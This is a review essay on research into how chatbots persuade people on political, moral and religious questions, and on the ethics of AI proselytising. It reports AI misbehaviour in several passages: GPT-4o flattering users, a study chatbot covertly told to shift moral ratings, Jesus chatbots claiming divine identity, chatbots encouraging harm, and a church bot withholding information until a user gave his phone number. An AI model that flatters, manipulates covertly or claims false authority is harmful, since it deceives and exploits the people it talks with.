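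GPT-4o flattered people or avoided seriously challenging them in about nine conversations out of ten. People in these conversations felt that it agreed with them and found it more persuasive than other participants did, but their opinions changed no more. This behaviour could still have a modest effect on opinions, since few conversations lacked it and the researchers did not assign it at random. Even so, tests that ask users whether they found a chatbot persuasive may not show whether it changed their minds.

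### Are chatbots better than people at this?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders (pooled effect size 0.02). This would also be the result if both persuaded people equally well, so it isn't evidence that AI fails to persuade. Results varied a good deal between studies. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are very weak by today's standards.

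Newer models are clearly more persuasive than expert humans, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with several groups of people, in experiments with 6,923 participants. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. AI still beat the debaters by 4.6 points, and it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

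The debaters then studied their old conversations and practised against the AI, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. They matched the AI's persuasiveness only when the researchers made it write messages as short as theirs and send them as slowly. This cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, but because the messages were also shorter and slower, the test can't show that the number of claims was solely responsible. Across all the human and AI groups, however, those that made more claims persuaded more. Accuracy mattered less, and participants were very poor at noticing inaccurate claims.

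In a further experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked with professional fundraisers. Donating is a real action, though a small one that people could take immediately. The fundraisers had to type and might have done better face to face.

A few studies have found no effect. Conway (2025), in *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, reports that a three-round conversation typically left people's belief in election fraud unchanged. The study had 25 participants, 15 of whom discussed the election. A study that small would miss even a conventionally large effect about half the time. Still, many people do finish these conversations without changing their minds.

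### From paid surveys to daily life

That is also true in more successful experiments. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their minds, while the rest changed substantially early on and then drifted part of the way back. A recruiter would presumably most like to find people in the second group.

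The effect of a conversation fades after it ends. In the UK political experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in their contests between AI and human persuaders again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also undetectable after four and a half months. This fading matters more to a church than to a campaign, which can hold its conversations just before the vote.

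Participants in these experiments also give the chatbot a degree of attention that is scarce in ordinary life. Researchers pay them to take part and often exclude those who fail attention checks. The political conversations in the newer experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants in the UK study could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so many seem to have found the discussion interesting. However, they had already signed up for a study, and someone busy with everyday tasks may not want to discuss immigration with a chatbot for a quarter of an hour.

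Reach can therefore matter more than persuasive power. If a campaign offers a chatbot to a million voters, 1 per cent use it, and it moves each user by 10 points, the average shift across all the voters is 0.1 points. An advertisement that everyone saw would do better if it moved each person by just 0.2 points. The chatbot might still be worth having if most of its users were undecided.

The experiments may be a poor guide to daily life for other reasons too. Nature Asia points out that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made some wary and others more willing to listen. They usually heard only one side, whereas voters in a real campaign hear from opponents, journalists and friends. Most participants talked to an unfamiliar chatbot once or a few times, and these experiments did not follow anyone through months of daily use. Someone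 who uses a trusted app every evening might be easier to persuade, or might stop noticing its arguments.

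## Can AI change moral and religious convictions?

A conversation with an AI can change how people judge moral dilemmas and everyday wrongs, and some of the change lasts at least two weeks. Researchers know much less about AI's effect on religious convictions. They have surveyed believers about their trust in AI and tested robot preachers, but apparently nobody has run a randomised test of whether talking with a chatbot changes a person's faith.

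Moral questions are a harder test for a chatbot than most political ones, because political chatbots rely heavily on facts, and facts alone cannot settle whether it is right to kill one person to save five. Psychologists had reasons to expect that chatbots could change people's moral views and reasons to expect that they would fail. People often resist moral persuasion because they suspect the persuader of a hidden motive, and they may suspect a machine less. But moral judgement draws on emotion, and many people distrust moral advice from something they think has no feelings.

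### Rules and outcomes

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, University of Cambridge, 2026) tested two chatbots built on GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules (deontology) and one that reasoned from consequences (utilitarianism). In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with a randomly assigned chatbot and judged each one again. The discussions were short, averaging about two and a half exchanges per dilemma. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 dilemmas again without AI.

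Someone who starts accepting more harmful acts may care more about outcomes or less about rules. To separate these, the researchers used process dissociation, which needs two kinds of dilemma. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, so rules and outcomes conflict. For example, a doctor might injure one patient to save five lives. In the other ten, a similar act does little good, so rules and outcomes both count against it. The doctor might injure the patient to spare five people a mild cold.

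The method assumes that concern for outcomes settles a person's answer with probability U. When it doesn't, concern for rules makes the person reject the harm with probability D. This gives two equations:

share of harms rejected when rules and outcomes agree = U + (1 − U) × D

share of harms rejected when they conflict = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives U, and dividing the lower line by (1 − U) gives D. If someone rejects the harm in nine of the ten dilemmas where rules and outcomes agree, and in six of the ten where they conflict, U is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and D is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86.

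Each chatbot strengthened the concern it was built around and left the other roughly unchanged. The table shows the difference between the two groups of users as Cohen's d.

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for rules | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Concern for outcomes | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

After two weeks, about three-fifths of the gap in concern for rules and about three-quarters of the gap in concern for outcomes remained. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the chatbots' arguments and were not just going along with them. That may be true, but the final test used the same 20 dilemmas people had already discussed and judged, so some people may have remembered their answers or wanted to be consistent. Testing them on new dilemmas would have shown whether they had taken on a principle they could apply elsewhere.

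This experiment also compared the chatbots only with each other. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group who judged the dilemmas on their own. Compared with that group, users of the rule-based chatbot showed more concern for rules (d = 0.77) and less for outcomes (d = −0.75). Users of the outcome-based chatbot showed more concern for outcomes (d = 0.67) but no clear difference in concern for rules.

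Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies on a 7-point scale. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot, by raising concern for rules, lowered agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The estimated falls in agreement ranged from 0.22 points for banning most private gun ownership to 0.52 for a right to abortion. Support for torturing terrorists and for compulsory military service also fell, so the shift was not simply to the left or right. The outcome-based chatbot had no significant effect of this kind on any policy.

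The researchers think that people who care more about rules see a new policy as an action that might do wrong, and feel safer leaving the law alone. Every policy in the study was a proposed change, so it is hard to tell a moral objection from a general dislike of change.

These policy effects are less certain than the effects on the dilemmas, because the researchers estimated them in two steps. The chatbot raised concern for rules, and people with more concern for rules liked the policies less. Only the first step used random assignment. People who care a lot about rules may differ in other ways, such as being more religious, that also affect their views on abortion. If the estimates are right, a chatbot that teaches only ethics could influence how its users vote.

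### Small changes and large effect sizes

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied milder cases, such as a teacher who hits a dozing student's hand with a ruler and a man who loudly tells his wife that her dinner tastes awful. Fifty-three young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9 and how much punishment it deserved. After rating each scenario, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. In four of the eight rounds the chatbot discussed the scenario, and in the other four it discussed a neutral topic, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

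The chatbot that discussed the scenarios ran on Doubao, a Chinese model from ByteDance. Its prompt cast it as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" but told it to push people's ratings in a particular direction without saying so. If someone rated an act above 5, the chatbot stressed excuses, such as pressure on the wrongdoer or the chance to repair the damage. If the rating was below 5, it stressed foreseeable harm and better alternatives. For a rating of exactly 5, it chose a direction at random.

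| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later | Published d (just after; two weeks later) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 | 1.58; 2.27 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 | 0.83; 1.05 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 | No significant change |

All four values of d are large, but at first the lenient arguments moved people by only half a point and the strict ones by a point and a quarter. On a 100-point scale, those changes would be about 6 and 16 points, roughly the same as in the political experiments.

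The published values are large partly because the lenient group contains only ratings above 5 and the strict group only ratings below 5, so the spread within each group is small. Even with this small spread, dividing the immediate changes by the spread of the ratings before and after gives about 0.95 for the strict arguments and 0.58 for the lenient ones, well below the published values. The abstract also gives the largest value as 2.07, while the main text gives 2.27.

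The sample was small and the groups were uneven. Six people did not return after two weeks. Of the 47 who returned, 21 had never rated a discussed scenario below 5, so the most striking result comes from 26 people.

Regression to the mean is a bigger problem. Even without any persuasion, people who give unusually high ratings tend to give lower ones next time, and those who give unusually low ratings tend to give higher ones. This chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, so its effect is easy to confuse with regression to the mean. The study's overall measure of persuasion doesn't solve this, because it counts any move towards the middle as a success for the persuasive chatbot, while upward and downward moves after neutral chats cancel out.

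The researchers did run a better check, comparing each group with neutral-chat ratings that had started on the same side of 5. Just after the conversation, persuasion still had an effect in both directions, though the result for lenient arguments was only just significant (p = 0.045). Two weeks later, high ratings in the neutral condition had fallen too, as regression to the mean predicts, while the persuaded ratings had not changed significantly since the conversation. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that persuasion lasted. But the gap between persuaded and unpersuaded ratings had therefore narrowed, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that the effect grew stronger. Randomizing the chatbot's direction for every rating would have avoided much of the problem.

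The conversations had a weak effect on how much punishment people wanted. There was a small overall shift immediately afterwards, but it had disappeared two weeks later. Lenient arguments never had a significant effect, and strict ones had one only at the follow-up. The effect may have been weak because the chatbot's instructions concerned immorality, not punishment. People can also come to see an act as more immoral without wanting harsher punishment for it.

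Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers infer that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. That is plausible, but participants could also have noticed the attempt and still liked the chatbot.

Both studies show that an AI can change judgements about particular cases. It is harder to tell whether it can change a conviction, which a person holds firmly and will make sacrifices to keep. Persuading someone to judge a rude husband less harshly is much easier than persuading a vegetarian to eat meat. The Hong Kong team deliberately chose acts that people in a pilot study had found moderately wrong, which left room for ratings to move either way.

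### Four religious outcomes

A sponsor that wants to convert people to a religion might hope to change their trust in a source, their stated beliefs, their practice or their membership of a community. One of these can change without the others. Someone can trust a chatbot to explain the Trinity without believing the doctrine, believe it without praying, or pray for years without joining a church.

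| Outcome | Example | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the source | Valuing an AI's spiritual advice as highly as a pastor's | What people say they trust, and how often they ask |
| Stated belief | Being surer that God exists after a conversation | Changes in moral judgements, but apparently not in religious belief |
| Practice | Praying, fasting or giving money | Donations after a robot's sermon, and people's own reports that AI helped |
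| Joining a community | Baptism, or still attending a year later | Nothing beyond individual stories |

A chatbot that changes people's attitudes will not necessarily change their behaviour. In politics, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, but that effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated.

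### Trust

Many American Christians say they trust AI on spiritual matters. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) surveyed 1,514 US adults online in November 2025. Thirty per cent agreed that spiritual advice from AI is just as trustworthy as advice from a pastor. Among practising Christians, 34 per cent agreed and 60 per cent disagreed. Among Millennials, 44 per cent agreed. Barna, a company that studies religion, produced the research with Gloo, a faith-technology company with a stake in the subject.

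The answers are hard to interpret because a person who trusts neither pastors nor AI could agree that the two are equally trustworthy. This matters most for the figure covering all adults, since practising Christians presumably have some trust in their pastors. On a separate, clearer question, 48 per cent of practising Christians said they would trust AI's advice on growing spiritually, compared with only 12 per cent of the 442 Protestant pastors in a companion survey.

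People who trusted AI often worried about it too, since someone can find a chatbot useful and still fear what it will do to others. Among practising Christians, 83 per cent were concerned that AI would misinterpret scripture, and 73 per cent that people would lose their faith because of it.

Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 695 Americans in two rounds in 2025 for *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* and found that religious people asked chatbots for moral advice more often than others did. How often people asked was more closely linked to how often they prayed and attended services (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33) than to how religious they said they were (0.21 and 0.27). Even the strongest of these correlations leaves about nine-tenths of the variation unexplained.

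The main explanation seems to be that religious people ask for more moral advice in general. The researchers measured how often people consulted 13 sources that were neither AI nor religious, and this habit accounted for most of the link with religious behaviour. Religious people were also somewhat more likely to see chatbots as an authority on morals. A belief that moral questions have objective answers explained almost nothing, although the researchers had thought it might make people care less about who gives the answer.

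Religious users appear to be consulting AI in addition to their other advisers, rather than replacing a priest with it. Zheng and colleagues relied on self-reports collected only once from each person, so they cannot show whether religion causes people to consult AI. They also did not measure whether anyone followed the advice.

### Belief

Searches of the web and research databases found no randomised study of whether conversations with a chatbot change religious belief or lead to conversion. One may exist, but there is certainly little research in this field. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) describes existing work on AI and spiritual reflection as mostly conceptual or limited to particular systems.

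The closest available evidence comes from users' own reports. Meservy, Broadbent and colleagues (2025), in *Techno-spirituality*, let people around the world try a prototype spiritual chatbot and rate its effect on their faith. Many liked getting instant answers to difficult questions without being judged, and some preferred the chatbot to faith leaders, family or friends. Others worried about relying on it in place of traditional practices. The consensus was that such chatbots could strengthen faith.

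The participants were a convenience sample of volunteers who were easy to reach, and people who enjoy a tool tend to credit it with good effects. The experiment on feminism suggested that people can find a chatbot persuasive without changing their minds. Someone who says a chatbot deepened her faith may be right, but her opinion of the chatbot is a poor measure of that change.

AI might also affect belief without arguing for anything. Curiosmos mentions a University of Chicago study in which reading about AI's abilities slightly lowered people's reported belief in God. Religion Unplugged's *Chatbots And The Soul* describes a possible reason, suggested by scholars at Chicago and Northwestern: people have long turned to gods and clergy with practical problems humans could not solve, and technology now makes some of those problems look solvable. If so, a church's chatbot could argue well for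 God and still make God seem less necessary because it is so capable. That is speculation, and reading about AI is very different from discussing one's doubts with it.

A well-made chatbot could probably move an undecided person's rating of how likely it is that God exists by a few points. The moral experiments changed people's views on questions that facts could not settle, and debunking reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Many religious arguments also involve checkable claims, such as when a gospel was written, and an AI's wide knowledge would help with those.

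However, a shift of a few points on a belief scale may mean little in religion. Someone who moves from 40 to 50 out of 100 on whether God exists is still unsure and has no obvious reason to act differently. Devout users may already be near 100, so a chatbot that serves them would show almost no effect on this measure even if it kept some of them from leaving their religion.

### Practice

The main experiments on AI and religious practice used robots and predate today's chatbots. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) begins with a study at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar gives sermons. The researchers paid 398 visitors 1,000 yen each (about $8) to answer a survey and invited them to donate some of the money to the temple. Of those who had heard Mindar, 68 per cent donated, compared with 80 per cent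 of those who had heard a human preacher.

Visitors had chosen which preacher to hear, and Mindar's audience was already less religious, with 39 per cent believing in God compared with 62 per cent of the human preacher's audience. The difference in giving remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but they could not adjust for every difference between the audiences, and the preachers gave different sermons.

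A second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, fixed both problems. A robot and a human gave the same sermon on different days, chosen at random. Among the 239 visitors who took part, those who heard the robot donated roughly a quarter less than those who heard the human. They were also less willing to hand out flyers for the temple and slightly less willing to pass on the sermon's message. But the researchers randomised days, not people, and the study lasted only two weeks, so an unusual day or two could have affected the result more than the number of visitors suggests.

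In the third study, 274 religious Americans, recruited as Christians, read a sermon online. One of the researchers had written it, but some participants were told that it came from an AI and others that it came from a preacher. They then imagined hearing it at their own place of worship. Those in the AI group expected to feel less committed, averaging 5.41 out of 10, compared with 6.41 in the preacher group.

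Jackson and colleagues attribute these results to differences in credibility. Religious leaders show that they believe what they preach by doing things that would be foolish if they didn't believe it, such as fasting or staying celibate. A robot can't make such sacrifices because it can't feel hunger or want a family. In the online study, people rated the AI author's credibility at 4.40 out of 10 and the human author's at 7.55.

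The paper's title refers to robots undermining commitment, but all three studies compared a robot with a human preacher. None compared a robot with no preacher, so hearing Mindar may have left visitors more committed than hearing nothing. The missing comparison matters for an app used at midnight, when the alternative is usually no conversation. A robot reciting a fixed sermon also cannot answer questions, and answering questions is what chatbots do best.

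The robot studies may also be more consistent with the surveys than they first appear. People can want a leader who has made sacrifices for the faith and still ask a machine what a passage in Romans means, so a chatbot could be a good reference tool even if it preaches poorly.

Survey answers about religious practice are more favourable to AI. Gloo's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority in Americans' Lives* reports that about four in ten practising Christians say AI has helped them with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth. That figure combines three kinds of help, and looking up a verse is a much smaller step than starting to pray every morning. It also covers only people who already practise their religion.

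The psychologist David DeSteno doubts that chatbots can do much for moral growth. According to Religion Unplugged, he argues that emotions such as gratitude, awe and guilt require a body, and that people get religion's benefits by worshipping, singing, meditating or fasting. This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot can practise a religion, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can help a person practise one, because the user has a body and a chatbot can remind her to fast or suggest that she go to a service.

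### Joining

Joining a community is the outcome that missionary sponsors usually want most, but it has the least evidence behind it. Results for the other three outcomes are a poor guide to whether people will join, because personal ties have mattered so much in past conversions. A chatbot might get someone to trust it, agree with it and pray with it without bringing her any closer to joining a congregation.

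Believers in AI evangelism have in mind cases like that of the young woman who came to faith after consulting ChatGPT. Evangelicals Now reports that she was going through a "difficult patch" and that ChatGPT's answers included a verse from Philippians telling readers not to be anxious but to pray. The newspaper got the story from the International Fellowship of Evangelical Students, a Christian student movement, so she presumably had some contact with other Christians before or after using ChatGPT.

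## When is it wrong for an AI to persuade someone about religion or ideology?

If ChatGPT played a part in that young woman's conversion, few people would say that anyone wronged her, and many would see no harm in a church building a chatbot to convert people on purpose. In *Elimination of all forms of religious intolerance*, Bielefeldt (2012), then the UN's expert on freedom of religion, counts trying to convert others by non-coercive persuasion as a human right. States may restrict this right, unlike the rights to change religion and not to be forced to change it, which are absolute. But a state must show clear evidence that the restriction is necessary, and a vague ban on "proselytism" does not qualify. Atheists have the same right to persuade, so a secular group could run a chatbot to talk people out of religion.

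The right belongs to the sponsor, since a chatbot has no legal rights. International law also protects users' freedom to seek and receive information through any medium, so a ban on such chatbots would limit that freedom for people who want to ask them questions.

That interest is greatest where asking a person is dangerous. Bielefeldt reports that in some countries converts can lose their marriage, their inheritance or custody of their children, and that a few states punish conversion with death. The Alabama Baptist reports that Transform Iran, the ministry behind the chatbot Kairos, gives Iranians a free VPN (software that hides which sites someone visits) because many VPNs there are expensive or infect the user's device. Using an AI-generated presenter also keeps the authorities from threatening a human presenter's relatives in Iran, according to Mission Network News' *Heart4Iran introduces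 Mohabat GPT*.

Transform Iran (2025) promises that people can use Kairos "securely", but Transform Iran sponsors the chatbot. A VPN doesn't erase a conversation from a phone that the police seize. A hostile government could also build a Christian-looking chatbot to identify the people who use it. Still, a woman in Tehran with questions about Jesus may have no safer source, and a general ban on persuasive chatbots would harm her far more than someone in Texas.

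### What makes influence manipulative

Some methods of persuasion are unacceptable even for someone who has a right to persuade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most philosophers' accounts of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

Literally bypassing reason would require something like a subliminal message that makes people act without thinking. A chatbot can hardly do that, because users have to understand what it tells them. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more loosely, as hidden influence that the target could not easily notice. This definition covers Maya, the imagined chatbot that poses as a fellow student while recruiting for a political movement, but it leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which everyone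 notices. Counting all non-rational influence as manipulation would be too broad, because it would include a shocking picture of a smoker's lungs and probably most hymns.

Robert Noggle's version of the trickery account holds that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of these standards. Philosophers disagree about whose view of the standards counts. Suppose a preacher frightens a listener with hell. Noggle and Claudia Mills judge a persuader by what he himself thinks is a good reason, so on their view a preacher who believes in hell is not tricking anyone. Jason Hanna judges by whether the reason really is a good one, which here would require finding out whether hell exists. Courts and regulators can't do that, so the persuader's own standards are the more practical test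 in public life.

Michael Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that the trickery account fails, although it fits many familiar cases. He defines manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which someone uses a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person any good reasons. Under this definition, which suits AI well, a sponsor that tells its software to maximise sign-ups and never asks how would be manipulating people, even if nobody planned to lie.

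A persuader can pressure someone without saying anything false. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who doubts that a drug is the best choice but takes it because the doctor would be upset by a refusal. The patient could refuse, so this is not coercion, but refusing is awkward. A chatbot can create the same awkwardness by sounding hurt when a user wants to leave.

Manipulation can also work through the target's own good reasoning. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons for their own ends. For example, a campaign's chatbot might learn that a voter is a Baptist and start quoting Baptist hymns. The voter would sensibly infer that the candidate shares his values, as the campaign intended when it chose the hymns.

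Most philosophers accept that manipulation is sometimes justified, for example to make a terrorist reveal where a bomb is. A sponsor who believes that unbelievers face eternal punishment could claim that saving them is even more urgent, but rival faiths and revolutionary parties could claim the same urgency, and people would then have to accept manipulation from all of them. Many missionaries also reject the argument on religious grounds. *Christian Witness in a Multi-Religious World* (2011), a code that the Pontifical Council for Interreligious Dialogue agreed with two worldwide Protestant-led bodies, warns that Christians who use deception or coercion "betray the gospel". It treats conversion as ultimately the work of the Holy Spirit, and asks that anyone changing religion have enough time to reflect and prepare.

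### Witness and improper pressure in two Greek cases

Greek police had arrested Minos Kokkinakis, a retired businessman and Jehovah's Witness, more than sixty times for proselytism. In March 1986 he and his wife spent ten or fifteen minutes in the home of a Mrs Kyriakaki in Crete, talking about peace and reading to her from a religious book. Her husband, the cantor at a local Orthodox church, told the police.

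Greek law made it a crime to try to undermine someone's religious beliefs through inducements or fraud, or by taking advantage of their "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety". An appeal court upheld Kokkinakis's conviction, reasoning that he had analysed scripture skilfully and that Mrs Kyriakaki did not know enough doctrine to challenge him. She had testified that the conversation did not influence her beliefs.

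In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had violated Kokkinakis's freedom of religion by convicting him of proselytism. The Court distinguished bearing Christian witness from improper proselytism but did not define the latter in general terms. It said improper proselytism could include offering material or social advantages, improperly pressuring people in distress or need, or even using violence or brainwashing. It found that the Greek courts had merely repeated the wording of the law without showing what was improper about Kokkinakis's methods.

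The judges in Kokkinakis v Greece disagreed about proselytism. Judge Valticos, in a dissent reproduced by Lexploria, thought the Greek law protected people from the "rape of the beliefs of others". Judge De Meyer considered proselytism "perfectly legitimate in itself", as quoted in *Kokkinakis v Greece Landmark ECHR Decision Remains Prominent After 30 Years* on the Jehovah's Witnesses' website.

The ruling suggests that skilful persuasion is not improper in itself, even when the listener knows much less. This helps defenders of AI persuasion, since the best models now beat elite debaters and few users could challenge them on the history of the early Church. But the case concerned a retired man with a book, and a court might see things differently if the persuader were better than any human. Mrs Kyriakaki also testified that she would not have let the couple in if they had told her they were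 Jehovah's Witnesses. The Court did not think this was enough to justify a conviction, but it is a reasonable complaint, and a user could make it about any chatbot that reveals its purpose late.

Five years later, in *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights considered the convictions of three Pentecostal air force officers who had tried to convert men of lower rank. One airman recalled about thirty religious discussions with one officer and fifty with another. The officers made no threats and offered no rewards, but the Court accepted their convictions for approaching the airmen because military rank makes it hard for a subordinate to withdraw from a conversation. It found that the men had felt some pressure, "even if this pressure was not consciously applied". One of them had testified that he started the discussions himself and felt no pressure, but the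 Court deferred to the Greek judges who had heard his testimony.

Two of the officers had also tried to convert Anastassia Zounara, whose marriage was breaking down after her husband joined their church. By her account, they told her that the devil possessed her and her children, and she developed psychological problems. The Court found that Greece had been wrong to convict them for this. She had approached the officers first, nobody had shown that she needed special protection, and she had eventually been able to cut all ties with the church.

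| Situation | The Court's view | Closest equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A skilful speaker and a less informed listener | No improper means shown | An AI that knows more theology than its user |
| Repeated approaches by a superior officer | Improper pressure | A chatbot that an employer, school or army expects people to use |
| Repeated appeals to a distressed woman who was free to leave | No improper pressure shown | A church chatbot that a grieving user can close |
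| Material or social rewards for joining | Improper in principle | A chatbot that offers aid in return for baptism |

Users can close most belief-promoting chatbots without consequences, much as they can turn away a visitor at the door. This changes when the sponsor has power over the user's life. A civil servant whose ministry gives her a chatbot for studying the ruling party's ideology may find it as hard to ignore as a soldier would find an officer. Chatbots can also apply slight pressure, as when Apostle Stephen, the Nigerian-founded church's chatbot, withheld information about local congregations until a user gave his phone number.

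The judges were deciding what a state may punish, and people can reasonably hold themselves to a higher standard. Telling a distressed woman that the devil possesses her children may be cruel even if it is lawful. Bielefeldt similarly welcomes voluntary codes for missionaries but insists that states must not enforce them.

### The machine doesn't believe what it says

The political theorist Keith Dowding argues that persuaders in a democracy should appeal only to reasons they accept and emotions they share. Any chatbot seems to fail this test, because the same model will defend Catholicism or atheism depending on its system prompt, and there is little reason to think it holds either view.

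But a printed tract doesn't believe anything either, and nobody thinks that makes it dishonest. Its honesty depends on whether the people behind it accept its arguments. A diocese that believes what its chatbot teaches can meet Dowding's condition, but a marketing firm that promotes a faith it doesn't care about cannot. However, someone at the diocese has read every sentence of its tracts, while its chatbot composes new arguments for each user, including some that the diocese might reject as bad. A sponsor can claim to be sincere only if it checks a good sample of the chatbot's arguments.

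Personal testimony is harder to defend. A chatbot can accurately report that many people have found comfort in prayer, but if it says that prayer helped it through its own divorce, the story is false, even if the sponsor is sincere. Such stories also give the chatbot credibility that human believers earn by making sacrifices.

### It may claim sacred authority

Anné Verhoef, a philosopher at North-West University in South Africa, asked five Jesus chatbots six questions for *Artificial intelligence Jesus chatbots' challenge for theology*. The web pages for three of them made clear that the product was an AI or virtual version of Jesus, but in conversation four of the five said they were Jesus, and three of those four called themselves the Son of God. One chatbot greeted its visitor with "It is I, Jesus Christ," although it was advertised as "fully aware of his existence as an AI."

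When Verhoef asked chatbots that speak as Jesus whether there is a hell, three said yes and two avoided a direct answer. A Christian who hears a minister and a friend disagree about hell can weigh their opinions against each other, but an opinion given in the voice of Jesus is harder to weigh. The airmen in *Larissis* found it difficult to rebuff an officer, and a believer might find it much harder to rebuff someone who seems to speak as God. This is an inference from the case, because Verhoef questioned the chatbots and did not study their users.

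A chatbot that plays Jesus becomes a problem when it uses the character's authority to tell a particular person what to do, especially if the only disclaimer is at the bottom of a web page. Makers can reply that actors have played Jesus for centuries without anyone accusing them of fraud. The comparison is fair for an app that retells a parable in the first person, because users know what they have downloaded. But actors in a passion play don't advise individual audience members on their marriages, as a chatbot can.

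Verhoef also asks whether these products break the commandment against making images of God. This objection does not depend on users being misled, but it applies only to people who accept the commandment.

### It meets people in grief or loneliness

Under the missionaries' code, Christians should not exploit people's vulnerability and need for healing. Chatbots are available at the hours when people are most vulnerable, and users may tell them things they have told nobody else. *MessAIah*, an essay about an imaginary AI pastor, presents this availability as a benefit, because someone in crisis at three in the morning gets an answer. It then describes hypothetical software that scores each person's emotional state and uses the score to time requests for donations. The technology to do this exists, but there is no evidence that any religious sponsor does it.

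The essay mentions Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old who took his own life after months of intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. The researcher who wrote for Asia Times found many cases in which chatbots had encouraged harm after long spiritual conversations. These cases show that dependence and delusion can develop around a chatbot, but not how often this happens or whether the chatbot caused an illness or worsened one that had already begun.

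These cases also mostly involve products that nobody had set up to promote a faith. Setzer's chatbot played a fictional character. A church's chatbot might be safer, because the church can instruct it to refer troubled users to a person. But it might also be more dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality, because some churches teach about demons and divine messages. A human minister who told Zounara that she was possessed could at least see how she reacted.

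Refusing to discuss religion with anyone who is suffering would be a poor solution, because mourners have long turned to religion, and an atheist group may also want to comfort someone who has left a strict sect and lost her family. Bielefeldt argues that we have to judge case by case whether missionary work exploits vulnerable people. A sensible distinction is between answering a mourner's questions and using her grief to press her to join a religion.

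Children need more protection than adults. Bielefeldt notes that parents have a right to guide their children's religious upbringing, and that a child's own convictions deserve more weight as she matures. He prefers that maturity be judged case by case rather than by a fixed age. A Sunday-school teacher who knows the family can make that judgment, but a chatbot often can't tell whether it is talking to an eleven-year-old or an adult.

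### It earns more when people stay

All five of the chatbots in Verhoef's study carried advertisements, and one also sold subscriptions. Writing in Stuff, Verhoef warns that such products could become "a powerful tool of ruthless manipulation" and predicts that their theology will drift towards whatever is most popular. The chatbots' makers do have a financial motive to seek popularity, but the study can't show the drift because it doesn't follow the chatbots' answers over time. Two of the five described hell as a place of eternal torment or eternal separation from God, a teaching that doesn't obviously appeal to a wide audience.

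The prediction could come true even if no one intends it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses software that tries out many versions of a product and keeps the ones that hold people's attention. Some of those versions might work by making users anxious or guilty. Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation when no person chose the tactic. Some say manipulation requires intent, while others would apply the word to machines or blame careless designers. *Larissis* is a practical guide here, because the airmen felt pressure whether or not the officers meant to apply it. A sponsor that profits from long conversations should therefore have to look for such effects, even if it never intended them.

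Human clergy also need money, and being paid does not make them dishonest. Charities can face financial pressure too, since a ministry that reports salvation prayers to its donors has a reason to hurry people into saying them.

### One sponsor can hold millions of private conversations

A chatbot's sponsor can change one instruction and alter what millions of people are told that evening, each in a private conversation, whereas a missionary visits one home at a time and others there may overhear. *MessAIah* adds that the operator of an AI pastor would own a vast record of confessions and fears. That pastor is hypothetical, but any sponsor that stores conversations has a smaller record of the same kind.

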